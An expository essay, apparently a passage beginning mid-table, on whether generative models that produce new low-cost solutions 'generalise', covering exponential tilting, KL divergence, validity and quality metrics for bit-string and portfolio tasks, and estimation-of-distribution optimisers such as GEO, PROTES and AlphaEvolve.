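| 0 | 0 | Limit of 0 | 69.3 | 100% |

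Lowering the average objective value takes far more nats when it is already low. Going from 50 to 40 takes 2.0 nats, while going from 10 to 0 takes 32.5. At any temperature T, a further small reduction takes about 1/T nats per unit.

Any model whose samples all have c ≤ τ has a reverse KL divergence of at least −ln P(c ≤ τ), and the restricted distribution P_τ achieves this minimum. With a threshold of 20, the minimum is ln(1.8 billion), or 21.3 nats. The second model's divergence is 2 nats lower, but 44% of its strings are above the threshold.

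### Why a perfect model and a known cost may not suffice

One could try to avoid training a new model by sampling from the perfect one and weighting each sample by e^(−c/T). *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that estimating averages under a target distribution from reweighted samples of another generally takes about e^D samples, where D is the KL divergence KL(target ‖ sampled), which averages over the target.

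An average cost of 40 therefore takes about eight draws, an average of 30 about 3,700, and an average of 20 about 235 million, although the rule is accurate only to within a factor of a few hundred for that last figure. For the restricted distribution, e^21.3 is the 1.8 billion draws it takes on average to get one suitable string from the perfect model. The divergence grows in proportion to the length of the string, so the number of draws grows exponentially, and the same approach would be hopeless with 200 bits and a threshold of 40 ones.

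Statisticians who estimate the probability of rare events have the same problem. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, simulate a simple random system in which the chance of crossing a threshold falls from 19% to about 5 × 10⁻²⁰³ as they reduce the noise. Direct simulation becomes useless because almost no run crosses the threshold, so they draw from a distribution shifted towards the event and correct for the shift with weights. Their shifted samplers depend on the location of the most likely version of the event, which they find by optimisation rather than from the draws.

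### The same formula in language models

Developers of language models use this trade-off when they tune a model on a reward. The model before tuning (the reference model) takes the place of P, and the reward is the negative of the cost. A penalty proportional to the reverse KL divergence keeps the tuned model close to the reference. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence from the tilted reference model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* adds that varying the penalty's strength traces out the best achievable trade-off between reward and divergence, which is the target of many reinforcement-learning methods.

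The formula is much older than language models. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* attributes it to work in information theory from 1966 and 1975, and physicists know the tilted distribution as the Boltzmann distribution. According to Dymetman, control theorists derived the same form of solution in the 2000s, and researchers tuning language models later rediscovered much of this.

Reward tuning also shows that samples can't replace new evaluations. The reference model has learned from a very large sample of text, but that text doesn't determine which reward the developers have in mind. The new evaluations come from a reward function, which scores outputs that the model generates during tuning.

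### The price depends on the measure

The minimum in the table is for the reverse KL divergence. The ordinary KL divergence can be much smaller. Suppose a model draws each string from either the fair distribution or the second model, with equal probability. About 28% of its strings then have 20 ones or fewer. Its KL divergence from the true distribution is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for the same reason that mixing static into an image model barely changes its held-out likelihood. Its reverse KL divergence is about 8.9 nats.

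A model that produces 20 ones or fewer in 28% of its draws is at a total variation distance of at least 0.28 from the true distribution. Someone who compared models only by held-out likelihood might miss this and conclude that the mixture samples low-objective solutions while fitting the true distribution almost as well.

### How inferring the distribution can help

The two tasks often overlap more than they do in the coin-toss example, where the distribution is uniform and has no structure to learn. Suppose instead that the process tosses 50 coins and writes each result twice, so that every string is made up of the pairs 00 and 11. Every string from the restricted and tilted targets also has this form, because both targets are derived from P. A sampler that made each bit a one independently with probability 0.2 would produce such a string only about four times in a billion. A model that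 had inferred P and then tilted it would always produce one. The target here depends on both P and the cost function, so low-objective sampling requires learning P.

A perfect learner can also beat its training set by luck, without any information about the cost. Suppose there are n training examples and a perfect model produces m new ones, and that costs vary continuously so that no two are equal. All n + m outputs are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the cheapest. The probability that the cheapest is one of the new ones is therefore

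m / (n + m).

The chance that at least one new output beats every training example is 50% with as many new outputs as training examples, and 91% with ten times as many. A model that only repeats its training examples can never do this, so inferring the distribution is an advantage over copying it. The argument is standard in the mathematics of records, and *Exact record and order statistics of random walks via first-passage ideas* (2013) notes that the result does not depend on the shape of the distribution. The lecture notes *Extremes and Records* (2019) similarly derive a 1/k chance that the k-th draw beats all earlier ones.

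When objective values are whole numbers, ties lower the probability that the best new string beats the best training string. With 1,000 training strings and 1,000 new ones from the fair coin, the best new string has a strictly lower objective value about 41% of the time, and the two tie about 17% of the time.

The m/(n + m) result applies when the data distribution gives probability to outputs that nobody has drawn yet. Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres seem to contradict it when they write that a model that perfectly matches its training distribution will never produce anything better than the solutions already seen, but their set-up is different. Their optimiser draws its training data from a pool of solutions it has already evaluated, so the training distribution gives zero probability to everything outside the pool, and a perfect model of it can only return members of the pool.

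Improvement by luck slows quickly, because each new record takes longer to reach than the last. The lowest-objective string among 1,000 fair strings typically has 34 ones, and among a million it typically has 26. The second model produces strings with 20 ones on average from the first draw.

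## What is the case for calling new high-quality samples generalisation?

A fund manager who asks a generative model for portfolios wants new ones that obey the fund's rules, preferably with low risk. Gili and colleagues have users like this in mind when they define generalisation as producing new, varied and good solutions. Such a user wants what they call an efficient generator, and an efficient learner of the true distribution is useful to that user only if it produces good new solutions.

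### The argument from use

A spam filter is useful because it works on emails outside its training set. Similarly, a model built to find solutions is useful because it finds ones that its training set lacks. This is why Gili and colleagues say that a model trained on every valid solution can only memorise.

Their other main argument is about measurement. Estimating a statistical distance takes far too many samples in high dimensions, and you can't tell from a single number what went wrong. By contrast, a computer can check some rules almost instantly, such as whether a portfolio holds exactly ten assets. Gili and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to bit strings with a rule that separates valid strings from invalid ones, which also lets them avoid the feature networks that image scores depend on.

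They see their approach as a complement to learning theory, which they say is better at showing how a problem's difficulty grows with its size.

### From new strings to good ones

The lowest level in the framework, pre-generalisation, requires only that a model produce something absent from its training set, even noise. Validity-based generalisation requires new outputs that are valid, and quality-based generalisation requires new valid outputs with low objective values.

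Suppose there are |S| valid strings, T of them are in the training set, and the model produces Q outputs. Let N_new be the number of outputs absent from the training set, N_valid the number of those that are also valid, and D_valid the number of different strings among the new valid outputs. The scores for pre-generalisation and validity are:

- exploration, E = N_new / Q
- fidelity, F = N_valid / N_new
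- rate, R = N_valid / Q = E × F
- coverage, C = D_valid / (|S| − T)

Together they distinguish several kinds of failure. A model that only copies has E = 0. A model that produces only noise has E near 1 but F = 0. A model that repeats a single new valid string has E, F and R all equal to 1, but its coverage is close to zero.

Quality has two main scores, both computed from new valid outputs only. The minimum value is the lowest cost in a batch of Q outputs, averaged over five batches to reduce the effect of luck:

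MV = (1/5) Σ_b min c(x), for x among the new valid outputs of batch b.

The utility U is the average cost of the 5% of new valid outputs with the lowest cost. A model passes either test if its score is lower than the training set's. Gili and colleagues also count the different new valid strings that have a lower cost than the best training example.

### Portfolios of ten assets

Gili and colleagues picked 20 stocks from the S&P 500 index. A 20-bit string encodes which of them a portfolio holds, and it is valid if it contains exactly ten ones. Of the 1,048,576 possible strings, 184,756 are valid. The models trained on 1% of the valid strings, about 1,848, and then produced 100,000 outputs.

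One model was a tensor network Born machine. It stores a number for every possible string compactly as a product of small matrices, one per bit, and gives each string a probability proportional to the square of its number. The mathematics comes from quantum physics, but the model runs on an ordinary computer. The other was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to produce examples that a second network, trained to detect generated examples, classifies as real.

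| Source of the strings | E | F | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor network | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.409 |
| GAN | 0.995 | 0.263 | 0.261 | 0.006 |
| GAN that collapsed onto one string | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.000005 |
| Random bits | 0.998 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Perfect learner (calculated) | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.418 |

The tensor network's coverage was 68 times the GAN's. About 26,000 of the GAN's outputs were new and valid, but only about 1,100 of them were distinct. Random bits covered far more of the valid set than the GAN did.

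This is weak evidence about classical models in general. The GAN was small, with a single hidden layer of 20 units, and an automatic search for better settings did not improve it. Gili and colleagues warn against extending their results to all GANs. In 2026, *"Train classical, deploy quantum" requires rethinking generalization*, which shares its senior author with the portfolio study, reported results on the same validity task for thirteen models. The larger transformers reached a coverage of 0.411 and the tensor network 0.408.

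### What the validity scores measure

A model that had learned the true distribution perfectly would generate each of the 184,756 valid strings with equal probability. It would repeat a training string 1% of the time and never produce an invalid one, as the last row of the table shows. The tensor network comes close to that row in every column. Gili and colleagues calculate that the network reached 97% of the coverage expected from a perfect model.

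They also varied the share of valid strings in the training set. Because they had defined the true distribution themselves, they could compute the KL divergence from it, as well as from the training set. These are averages over five training runs:

| Share used for training | F | C | KL divergence from the training set | KL divergence from the true distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.405 | 4.575 | 0.074 |
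| 50% | 0.986 | 0.416 | 0.702 | 0.009 |
| 100% | 0 | Undefined | 0.009 | 0.009 |

A perfect learner's divergence from the training set would be ln(|S|/T), which is 4.605 when the training set contains 1% of S and 0.693 when it contains 50%. The tensor network is close to both values. A much lower divergence would have been a bad sign, because only a model that favours its training strings can achieve it.

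When the training share is small, validity-based generalisation is mostly the same as distribution inference. The 2026 paper's results on 16-bit strings support this, since ranking its thirteen models by coverage gave nearly the same order as ranking them by KL divergence from the true distribution, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

The tensor network is equally close to the true distribution, at 0.009 nats, whether it is trained on 50% or 100% of the valid strings. But its fidelity drops from 0.986 at 50% to zero at 100%, because no valid string is left that would count as new.

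Even at 50%, a perfect learner doesn't get the best scores. Half its outputs would be training strings, so its rate would be 0.5 and its coverage 0.42. A model that spread all its probability evenly over the unseen half would have a rate of 1 and a coverage of 0.66, but an infinite KL divergence from the true distribution. The fund manager would still prefer this model. Gili and colleagues ask for a training share far below 1, where the difference between the two models is negligible, but the difference shows that they want something other than an accurate distribution.

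### Lower risk than any training example

For the quality test, Gili and colleagues reweighted the training strings by e^(−c/temperature), where c is the portfolio's risk and the temperature is the standard deviation of the risks in the training set. This is exponential tilting applied to the training data. Both models passed both tests:

| | Tensor network | GAN | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|
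| Minimum value | 0.1017 | 0.1024 | 0.1035 |
| Utility | 0.1049 | 0.1048 | 0.1059 |

The abstract also reports a ratio of 61 to 2 for portfolios better than any in the training set. The correct ratio is probably 61 to 4, because the results section lists 61 different portfolios for the tensor network and 4 for the GAN, and gives the difference as roughly a factor of 15.

Extra draws could explain most of the result on minimum value. Suppose a model has learned the training distribution perfectly but has no information about the objective. The best of its Q outputs beats the best of T training strings with probability Q/(Q + T), ties aside. With 100,000 outputs and 1,848 training strings, that is about 98%. Reweighting doesn't remove this effect. If the training strings were random draws from a reweighted distribution, and the model had learned that distribution perfectly, each training string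 and each output would still be equally likely to be the best. But the formula Gili and colleagues give suggests that they drew the strings uniformly and attached the weights afterwards. The outputs would then tend to have lower risk than the training strings, and the chance of beating the best training string would be even higher.

If they did draw the training strings uniformly, even random bits would probably pass. A batch of 100,000 random strings contains about 16,600 different new valid ones, and the best of these would beat the best training string about 90% of the time. On average, 99 valid strings would have a lower risk than the best training string. The random batch would contain about nine of those, while a perfect learner that ignores risk would produce about 41, and 61 or more roughly one time in four. The GAN produced four, fewer than expected from random bits.

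Gili and colleagues found that the minimum value kept falling as they drew more samples. When they repeated the test on ten other training sets, the tensor network reached a risk of 0.1017 every time, which is probably the lowest of any valid portfolio. The lowest risk in the training data ranged from 0.1018 to 0.1039, so the size of the improvement depended almost entirely on which strings happened to be in the training set.

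Another of their counts is better evidence that the tensor network had learned to favour low risk. They counted the different new portfolios with risk below the level that marks off the best 5% of the training samples. The tensor network generated 6,709. A perfect learner that ignored risk would have generated about 3,800 if the training strings were drawn evenly, and fewer if the selection had favoured low risk, because the cutoff would then be stricter. Extra draws therefore can't account for all 6,709.

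This success still fits the narrow definition, because the model learned the bias towards low risk from its weighted training data. Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres could describe the result as ordinary distribution inference with a different target.

A model can also do well on the quality scores and badly on the validity scores. The GAN had the better utility on nine of the ten other training sets, although its coverage on the validity task never exceeded about 0.01. Utility is an average cost, so a model can do well on it by repeating a few good strings many times. The GAN beat the best training example on only seven of the ten sets.

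### A test that extra draws cannot pass

Gili, Hibat-Allah and colleagues (2022), in *Do Quantum Circuit Born Machines Generalize?*, applied the same framework to quantum circuits simulated on an ordinary computer. Measuring such a circuit yields a random string of bits (12 in this study), and training adjusts the circuit so that its strings resemble the examples.

In the validity test, a string was valid if it contained exactly six ones, and the circuits trained on 30% of the 924 valid strings. The deepest circuit, with 16 layers, reached a fidelity of about 0.65, compared with 0.17 for random bits. Its coverage was 0.92 of the ideal, but random bits reached 0.91. With 10,000 outputs and only 4,096 possible strings, almost any varied source would have found most of the valid ones.

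The results support using several scores. Circuits with two and four layers had nearly the same KL divergence from the true distribution, 1.46 and 1.47. The shallower circuit covered more of the valid set but produced more noise, a difference that the divergence alone would not have revealed. A user who can easily discard invalid strings might prefer the shallower circuit.

Fidelity has a flaw, however, which they acknowledge. As the training share rose from 30% to 90%, the 16-layer circuit's fidelity fell from 0.64 to 0.22, while its divergence from the true distribution improved from 0.61 to 0.45. About three quarters of its outputs were valid in both cases. If a share v of a model's outputs is valid, spread evenly over the valid strings, and a fraction ε of those strings is in the training set, then

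F = v(1 − ε) / (v(1 − ε) + 1 − v).

With v = 0.76 and ε = 0.9, this gives 0.24, close to the measured value. Fidelity fell because fewer valid strings counted as new, while every invalid string still did.

The quality test used bit strings with an even number of 1s. A string's cost was minus the largest distance between neighbouring 1s, so 11010001 has a cost of −4. None of the 204 training strings had a cost below −7. Gili, Hibat-Allah and colleagues knew that a model could reach strings with a cost below −7 by producing enough outputs, so they measured the share of outputs below that threshold, which extra draws cannot raise.

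| Weighting of the training strings | Utility | Share with a cost below −7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.88 | 0.8% |
| By cost | −6.96 | 0.8% |
| By cost, at half the temperature | −8.89 | 5.6% |

Of the 2,048 valid strings, which have an even number of 1s, 25 (1.2%) have a cost below −7. As a baseline, a perfect learner that ignored cost would therefore produce these strings 1.2% of the time and have a utility of about −7. The milder weighting did not improve on this baseline. The stronger weighting raised the share to more than four times the baseline, so the circuit had extended the preference for widely spaced 1s beyond anything in its training set. The results for each weighting come from one typical run out of 15.

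Gili, Hibat-Allah and colleagues call the result remarkable. It is a success as low-objective sampling, but it looks poor as distribution inference. Applying the same weights to all 2,048 valid strings would give those with a cost below −7 roughly a third of the probability under the milder weighting and about nine tenths under the stronger one, far more than the circuit's 5.6%. But reweighting can't add probability to strings missing from the sample, so the training data badly misrepresented the tilted distribution. A supporter of the narrow definition could fairly say that the circuit never had a proper sample of any target except the even one.

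The same paper criticises the KL divergence because a model that reproduces its training set gets a perfect score. This is a good objection to measuring divergence from the training set, which was common in work on quantum models. It doesn't apply to divergence from the true distribution, which is infinite if the model only copies its training set and that set lacks at least one possible output.

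Gili, Hibat-Allah and colleagues also object to an error bound by Du et al., based on the maximum mean discrepancy, because it does not measure novelty. They say a model that memorises its data would have an error of exactly zero. That seems too strong, since a training set differs from the distribution it was drawn from. But the discrepancy between the two is small when the training set is large, so a model that copied it would still score well.

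### Does the framework scale?

*A Framework for Demonstrating Practical Quantum Advantage* (2023) argues that the approach is tractable and fair to all kinds of model because it requires only samples, not exact likelihoods. It uses the scores to compare the performance of quantum and classical models.

The claim holds for fidelity and rate, which are simple proportions that a few tens of thousands of outputs can estimate accurately, however long the strings are. Coverage is less informative when there are many valid strings. With 30 bits and exactly 15 ones, there are about 155 million valid strings, and 100,000 draws from a varied model almost never repeat one. According to the 2026 paper, coverage adjusted for the number of draws then becomes the same as the rate. A model that used only 1% of the valid strings, evenly, would still get an adjusted coverage of about 0.97, although its total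 variation distance from the true distribution would be 0.99. At that size, coverage can still detect a model that produces only a few thousand strings, but not one that leaves out most of the valid set.

High fidelity does not always come from learning. One of the thirteen models in the 2026 paper was a circuit that can output only strings with the required number of ones, so its fidelity was 1 by construction. On the 20-bit task with a 1% training share, it covered 0.305 of the unseen valid strings, compared with 0.41 for the best models.

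All the scores also depend on a clear rule for validity. The 2026 paper included a set of human genetic variants, for which no such rule exists, and counted a sequence as valid only if it was in the database. A realistic sequence that nobody had recorded therefore counted as an error. The paper acknowledges that the valid set may be uncertain in real applications.

### What each side would lose by giving up the word

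The dispute is largely about wording, but the choice of word affects which comparisons people think they need. If finding a low-risk portfolio is generalisation, the natural comparison for a tensor network is another generative model, such as a GAN. If it is optimisation, the tensor network should be compared with optimisers that are allowed the same number of evaluations. There are 184,756 valid portfolios, so a computer could also check them all.

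Gili and colleagues would lose some prestige if they dropped the word "generalisation". They call it "the gold standard for measuring the quality of a machine learning model", and their proposed race for practical quantum advantage benefits from that standing. They would lose little else, because "efficient generator" already describes what they want and all of their scores would work under that name.

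Using "generalisation" as Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres do would lose a useful link to learning theory. In the narrow sense, more iid data bring a suitable learner closer to its goal, whether it predicts labels or generates strings. But a learner cannot infer an objective from such data, however plentiful, if the objective played no part in producing them. Using one word for both tasks could lead people to expect that a better learner or a larger training set will also yield better solutions.

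They have less reason to object to the validity scores. Their informal definition of generalisation is "generating new samples that are meaningfully like given examples", which includes novelty and is close to what fidelity and coverage measure. Those scores also take little compute when the true distribution is unavailable.

The 2026 paper has largely moved to the narrow definition. It defines a model as generalising if its KL divergence from the true distribution is below a chosen level, and it treats coverage and fidelity as ways to judge this from samples. Under this definition, a model trained on every valid string could generalise perfectly. The paper does not score outputs by their objective value.

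## Do better generative models make better optimisers?

A perfect model of 100 fair coin tosses almost never produces a string with 20 ones or fewer, and nothing in the training strings indicates that anyone wants such strings. Evaluating new strings removes this limitation. Estimation of distribution algorithms (EDAs) do this by alternating between fitting a generative model to good solutions and evaluating the solutions it generates. Each round includes a small distribution-inference task, yet Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres often found that models better at this task made worse optimisers.

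### Evaluate, select, fit, sample

An EDA starts with a set of random solutions and repeats four steps:

1. Evaluate the objective for every solution in the set.
2. Select solutions with low values.
3. Fit a generative model to the selected solutions.
4. Sample new solutions from the model, and add them to the set or replace the old ones with them.

When the evaluation budget runs out, the algorithm returns the best solution it has found.

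Suppose we want to minimise the number of ones in a 100-bit string, using a model that treats every bit as independent. Each round draws 1,000 strings from the model, selects the 100 with the fewest ones, and refits the model to them. In the first round, every bit is a fair coin toss, so the strings average 50 ones and the selected 100 average about 41. The refitted model then makes each bit a one with probability of about 0.41, and the best tenth of its strings average about 33 ones. After five rounds, the selected strings average about 11 ones. This takes 5,000 evaluations, whereas sampling with fair coin tosses would take about 1.8 billion strings to produce even one string with 20 ones or fewer.

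EDAs grew out of genetic algorithms, which make new solutions by crossover (splicing parts of two good solutions) and mutation (changing parts at random). Splicing blocks of neighbouring bits works well if the bits that make a solution good are next to each other, but often they are not. An EDA replaces crossover with a model that can learn which bits belong together, even when they are far apart.

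*Evolutionary Computation* (2025) notes that any generative model can be used in principle, but a very simple one can miss what the good solutions have in common. Suppose the best four-bit solutions are 0000 and 1111, and the selected set contains equal numbers of each. Each bit is then 1 in half of the selected solutions, so a model that treats the bits as independent generates all sixteen strings with equal probability. A model that captured the dependence between bits would generate only the two good strings. *Harmless Overfitting* (Probst and Rothlauf, 2020) points out that when variables interact, the number of evaluations an independent-bit model needs can grow exponentially with problem size.

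The main argument for powerful generative models is that they should make better optimisers, but early attempts to use them were disappointing. According to the review *Gray-box optimization and factorized distribution algorithms* (2017), EDAs built on generative adversarial networks were not competitive, and the results from a deep Boltzmann machine, a neural network with several layers, did not seem to justify the effort of training it.

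### GEO and PROTES

The portfolio study by Gili and colleagues used a tensor network called a matrix product state, which computes a string's probability by squaring a product of small matrices. It stores two matrices per bit, one for each value, and their size is called the bond dimension. At bond dimension 1, the matrices are single numbers and the bits are independent. Larger matrices can represent more complicated dependence between bits, including bits that are far apart. For 107 bits, a matrix product state with bond dimension 5 stores about 5,300 numbers, while a full list of probabilities would have more than 10³² entries.

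*GEO* (Alcazar, Ghazi Vakili and colleagues, 2021) uses this model for generator-enhanced optimisation (GEO), which keeps a bank of the solutions it has evaluated. In each round, GEO draws a training set from the bank with probabilities proportional to e^(−cost/T). It then trains the model, samples from it, evaluates the new valid solutions and adds them to the bank.

The first solutions in the bank can come from another optimiser. In one test on all 500 stocks of the S&P 500, GEO started from the best 1,000 of 10,000 portfolios found by simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting those that make the solution worse. Over 20 runs, GEO found lower-risk portfolios on average than simulated annealing in about the same computing time. Compared separately with nine specialised portfolio optimisers, GEO was significantly better than two and statistically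 indistinguishable from the other seven. One of the two it beat builds on an independent-bit EDA. That result fits the argument for richer models, but GEO and that optimiser differ in many other ways.

Alcazar and colleagues regard the search for unseen solutions with low objective values as the fundamental idea behind generalisation. Their paper and the one by Gili and colleagues have the same senior author.

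*PROTES* (Batsheva, Chertkov and colleagues, 2023) also uses a matrix product state, but one that stores probabilities directly, without squaring. In each round, it draws a batch from the current model, picks the best few samples and takes some gradient steps to make them more probable. It carries the model over to the next round but keeps no bank.

The justification comes from REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning formula for increasing a model's average reward. If the reward is close to 1 for solutions almost as good as the best one and close to 0 for the rest, the formula reduces to the gradient of the best samples' log-likelihood. GEO follows the same kind of gradient to match a distribution, while PROTES follows it to improve the average output, and its model should end up concentrated on the minimum. With the same settings throughout, PROTES got the best result on 19 of 20 test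 problems in a comparison with seven other methods. PROTES is still in use, and *Higher-Order vs. Quadratic Binary Optimization* (2026) examines which of two ways of writing a problem suits it better.

### Three ways to make the model worse

Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres recognised both methods as EDAs and chose GEO for their main experiments. GEO's training data are independent draws from a known distribution over a finite bank, so they could calculate the exact KL divergence between that distribution and the model.

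The task was to choose between 20 and 30 of the 107 stocks in a Nasdaq index, holding equal amounts of each, so that the portfolio's returns varied as little as possible. More than 10²⁶ portfolios meet the size limits. Each stock too many or too few added a large penalty, so the search first learned to respect the limits and then reduced the risk. Each run started from 100 random portfolios. In every round, the algorithm drew 1,000 training examples from the bank, trained a new model from scratch, sampled 1,000 portfolios and evaluated any that were not yet in the bank. Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres did 40 runs for each setting and compared the results with the true optimum, which they found with a conventional solver.

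They first degraded the model by flipping each bit of its output with a small probability. The search worked best with a probability near 0.01, which changes about one stock per portfolio. Without any flips, the search had not found the optimum after 30 rounds. In each round they also trained a model without flips on the same data. That model had a lower KL divergence in nearly every case, and the gap widened as the flip rate rose.

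Next, they added Gaussian noise to every number in the trained matrices. This also raised the KL divergence, and the search did best with a noise standard deviation of about 0.035, rather than with no noise.

Finally, they varied the bond dimension from 2 to 20. The search tended to get worse as the bond dimension rose, even though larger models generally had a lower KL divergence. The measured divergences showed no sign of overfitting, which other researchers had suspected when they saw large bond dimensions perform poorly. An overfitted model would match its 1,000 training draws closely and the distribution behind them less well.

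The experiments also included NAS-Bench-301, a benchmark in which a predictor estimates how accurately a neural network design would classify small photographs. Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres report that adding random changes after sampling consistently improved optimisation.

### Exploration and exploitation

An optimiser has to divide its evaluations between exploitation (sampling near known good solutions) and exploration (trying different solutions that might lead to better ones). Genetic algorithms use crossover mainly to exploit and mutation to explore. GEO has only its generative model, which exploits by fitting the good solutions and explores only through its errors, so a better fit can leave too little exploration. Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres explain their results this way. They also found informally that training each model from scratch often helped, and they suspect that leftover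 randomness from the starting values added useful exploration.

They remedy this by adding a separate mutation step after sampling, with a rate the user can tune. Handa had already found in 2007 that mutation improved several EDAs, especially those with small populations.

To test the remedy, they combined mutation at a rate of 0.01 with a matrix product state of bond dimension 2, trained on draws from the best 1,000 solutions so far. They compared this solver with GEO, PROTES, two genetic algorithms and two EDAs based on a chain model, in which each bit depends directly only on the one before it. The problems were Knapsack (choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit) and Max-3SAT (setting true-or-false variables to satisfy as many three-part conditions as possible). Every solver had 60,000 evaluations per run. The table gives the number of runs, out of 50, that found the optimum:

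| Solver | Knapsack, 50 items | Knapsack, 100 items | Max-3SAT, 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix product state with mutation | 50 | 50 | 47 |
| Chain model with mutation | 50 | 50 | 47 |
| "TN Solver 2" | 50 | 49 | 37 |

No solver found the optimum on a Max-3SAT problem with 250 variables, but the two with mutation came within 1% on average.

It is unclear which method is in the last row, because the paper defines "TN Solver 2" as GEO but lists PROTES's default settings under that name. Even if the row is GEO, the comparison doesn't isolate mutation, because the new solver also restricts its training data to the best 1,000 solutions. A cleaner comparison is with the genetic algorithm that used the same kind of selection and the same mutation rate but ordinary crossover. That algorithm did worse than the two leading solvers, so the learned models contributed something.

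Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres expected that a better model would be more likely to improve the search once a separate step handled exploration. But a more powerful model gave no further improvement. Performance on these problems still fell when they raised the bond dimension, and the matrix product state did no better than the simple chain. They acknowledge that their explanation is intuitive, and that nobody has yet made it precise or tested it rigorously.

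### What a perfect fit would do

The reference distribution in these experiments covers only the bank, so a perfect model of it can find nothing new, and the KL divergence penalises new solutions directly. Let P be the reference distribution, b the share of model Q's outputs that are already in the bank, and Q_b the distribution of those outputs alone. Then

KL(P‖Q) = −ln b + KL(P‖Q_b).

The first term depends only on how often the model repeats known solutions, not on how good the new ones are. It is 0.69 nats if half of the outputs are new and 4.6 nats if 99% are.

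The reference distribution can also be narrow. Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres set the temperature so that the fifth-best solution was a third as likely as the best. If the costs in a large bank were evenly spaced, the five best solutions would make up 75% of the training draws and the ten best 94%. A bank with many more mediocre solutions than good ones would spread the draws more widely. Either way, a model that memorised the whole bank with the right frequencies would count as having inferred the distribution perfectly.

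Bit flips raise the divergence because they create portfolios outside the bank, which the search needs to make progress. If a model reproduces the bank exactly and then flips each of the 107 bits with probability 0.01, about 34% of its outputs stay the same, 37% differ in one stock and the rest differ in more. The divergence then rises from zero to as much as 1.08 nats.

So the experiments show that a closer fit to known solutions can hurt a search, but not that being better at inferring which unseen solutions are good would hurt it. Testing that requires a reference distribution with wider support, such as one that applies the same exponential weighting to every possible portfolio instead of only those in the bank. The unseen optimum would then be more probable than the best solution in the bank, and a perfect model would keep finding improvements at a low enough temperature. But this wider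 distribution is the tilted distribution discussed earlier, and the search has no sample from it.

In most EDAs the model covers the entire solution space most of the time, as *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2018) points out. The example with 100 bits shows that a worse model can still be the better optimiser in that case. The strings selected in the first round come from the distribution of fair coin tosses restricted to the best tenth, which covers about 10²⁹ strings. Suppose that each round's model matched the distribution of the selected strings perfectly, instead of treating the bits as independent. The second round would then select the best hundredth of all strings, the third the best thousandth, and so on. The selected strings would have these average numbers of ones:

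| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 41 | 37 | 33 | 30 | 28 |
| Independent-bit model | 41 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 11 |

The perfect model keeps improving, unlike a perfect model of GEO's bank. But the independent-bit model improves much faster, even though it fits the selected strings less well. Its KL divergence from their distribution is about 0.76 nats in the first round, and roughly a third of its outputs would not have been good enough to select.

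The independent-bit model's advantage comes from variety. The number of ones in the selected strings has a standard deviation of about 2, and a perfect model reproduces this narrow range. The independent-bit model doesn't, so its strings have a standard deviation of about 5 and the next round has better strings to choose from. The assumption of independence also suits this objective, because each bit contributes to it separately, but the same assumption ruins the search when the only good solutions are 0000 and 1111. The finding of Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres can therefore hold with wider support too, but it depends on whether the model's errors suit the problem.

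Probst and Rothlauf found that a neural network's errors can help the search. They used a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore solutions after random corruption. When this network overfits, it starts to copy its input to its output. Sampling begins from random bits, so an overfitted network's samples keep some of that randomness. The solutions stayed more varied, and the search ran longer and found better ones, particularly on problems designed to mislead local search. This result supports the exploration account with a different kind of model. But they recommend only slight overfitting and still think an EDA needs a model that accurately captures the dependencies between variables. In other models, overfitting means learning accidental patterns in the selected solutions, which usually harms the search.

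### Searches led by language models

Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres accept that powerful models can help, and mention searches in which optimisation probably wouldn't have been possible without large language models. They leave open how to ensure that a better model always helps.

The best-known search of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). It keeps a database of programs and their scores. At each step, it prompts a language model with several earlier programs, instructions and sometimes a description of the problem or relevant papers. The model proposes a change, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores the new program. Tested on more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications,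 the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

AlphaEvolve worked better with stronger language models. Its predecessor FunSearch did not benefit from larger ones, according to Novikov and colleagues. FunSearch changed a single short function and showed the model only earlier solutions, while AlphaEvolve can change whole files and gives the model much more context. Whether a stronger model helps may therefore depend on how much context it gets and how much code it can change.

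These successes don't contradict the GEO results, because "better" has a different meaning for a language model than for GEO's model. GEO's model learns only from the selected solutions, and it is better if it matches their distribution more closely. A language model has already learned a great deal about code and mathematics from its original training, and *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve does not train it on the target problem. The selected programs appear in the prompt as examples to improve on, so a better language model is one that is more capable of improving them, and one that only reproduced them in the right proportions would be useless.

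A language model helps partly because it tends to write sensible programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. They suggest that searching among programs favours simple, structured constructions, because many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions in code and a great many mediocre ones do not. They mostly had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for constructions instead of writing the constructions directly, so a single call to the language model could produce a program that examined millions of candidates.

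Knowledge from outside the search can help further. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compared searches with and without a step in which the system researches the literature. On predicting molecular properties, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.797 without this step and to 0.815 with it. On circle packing, the score rose from 0.389 to 2.735 without it and to 2.981 with it.

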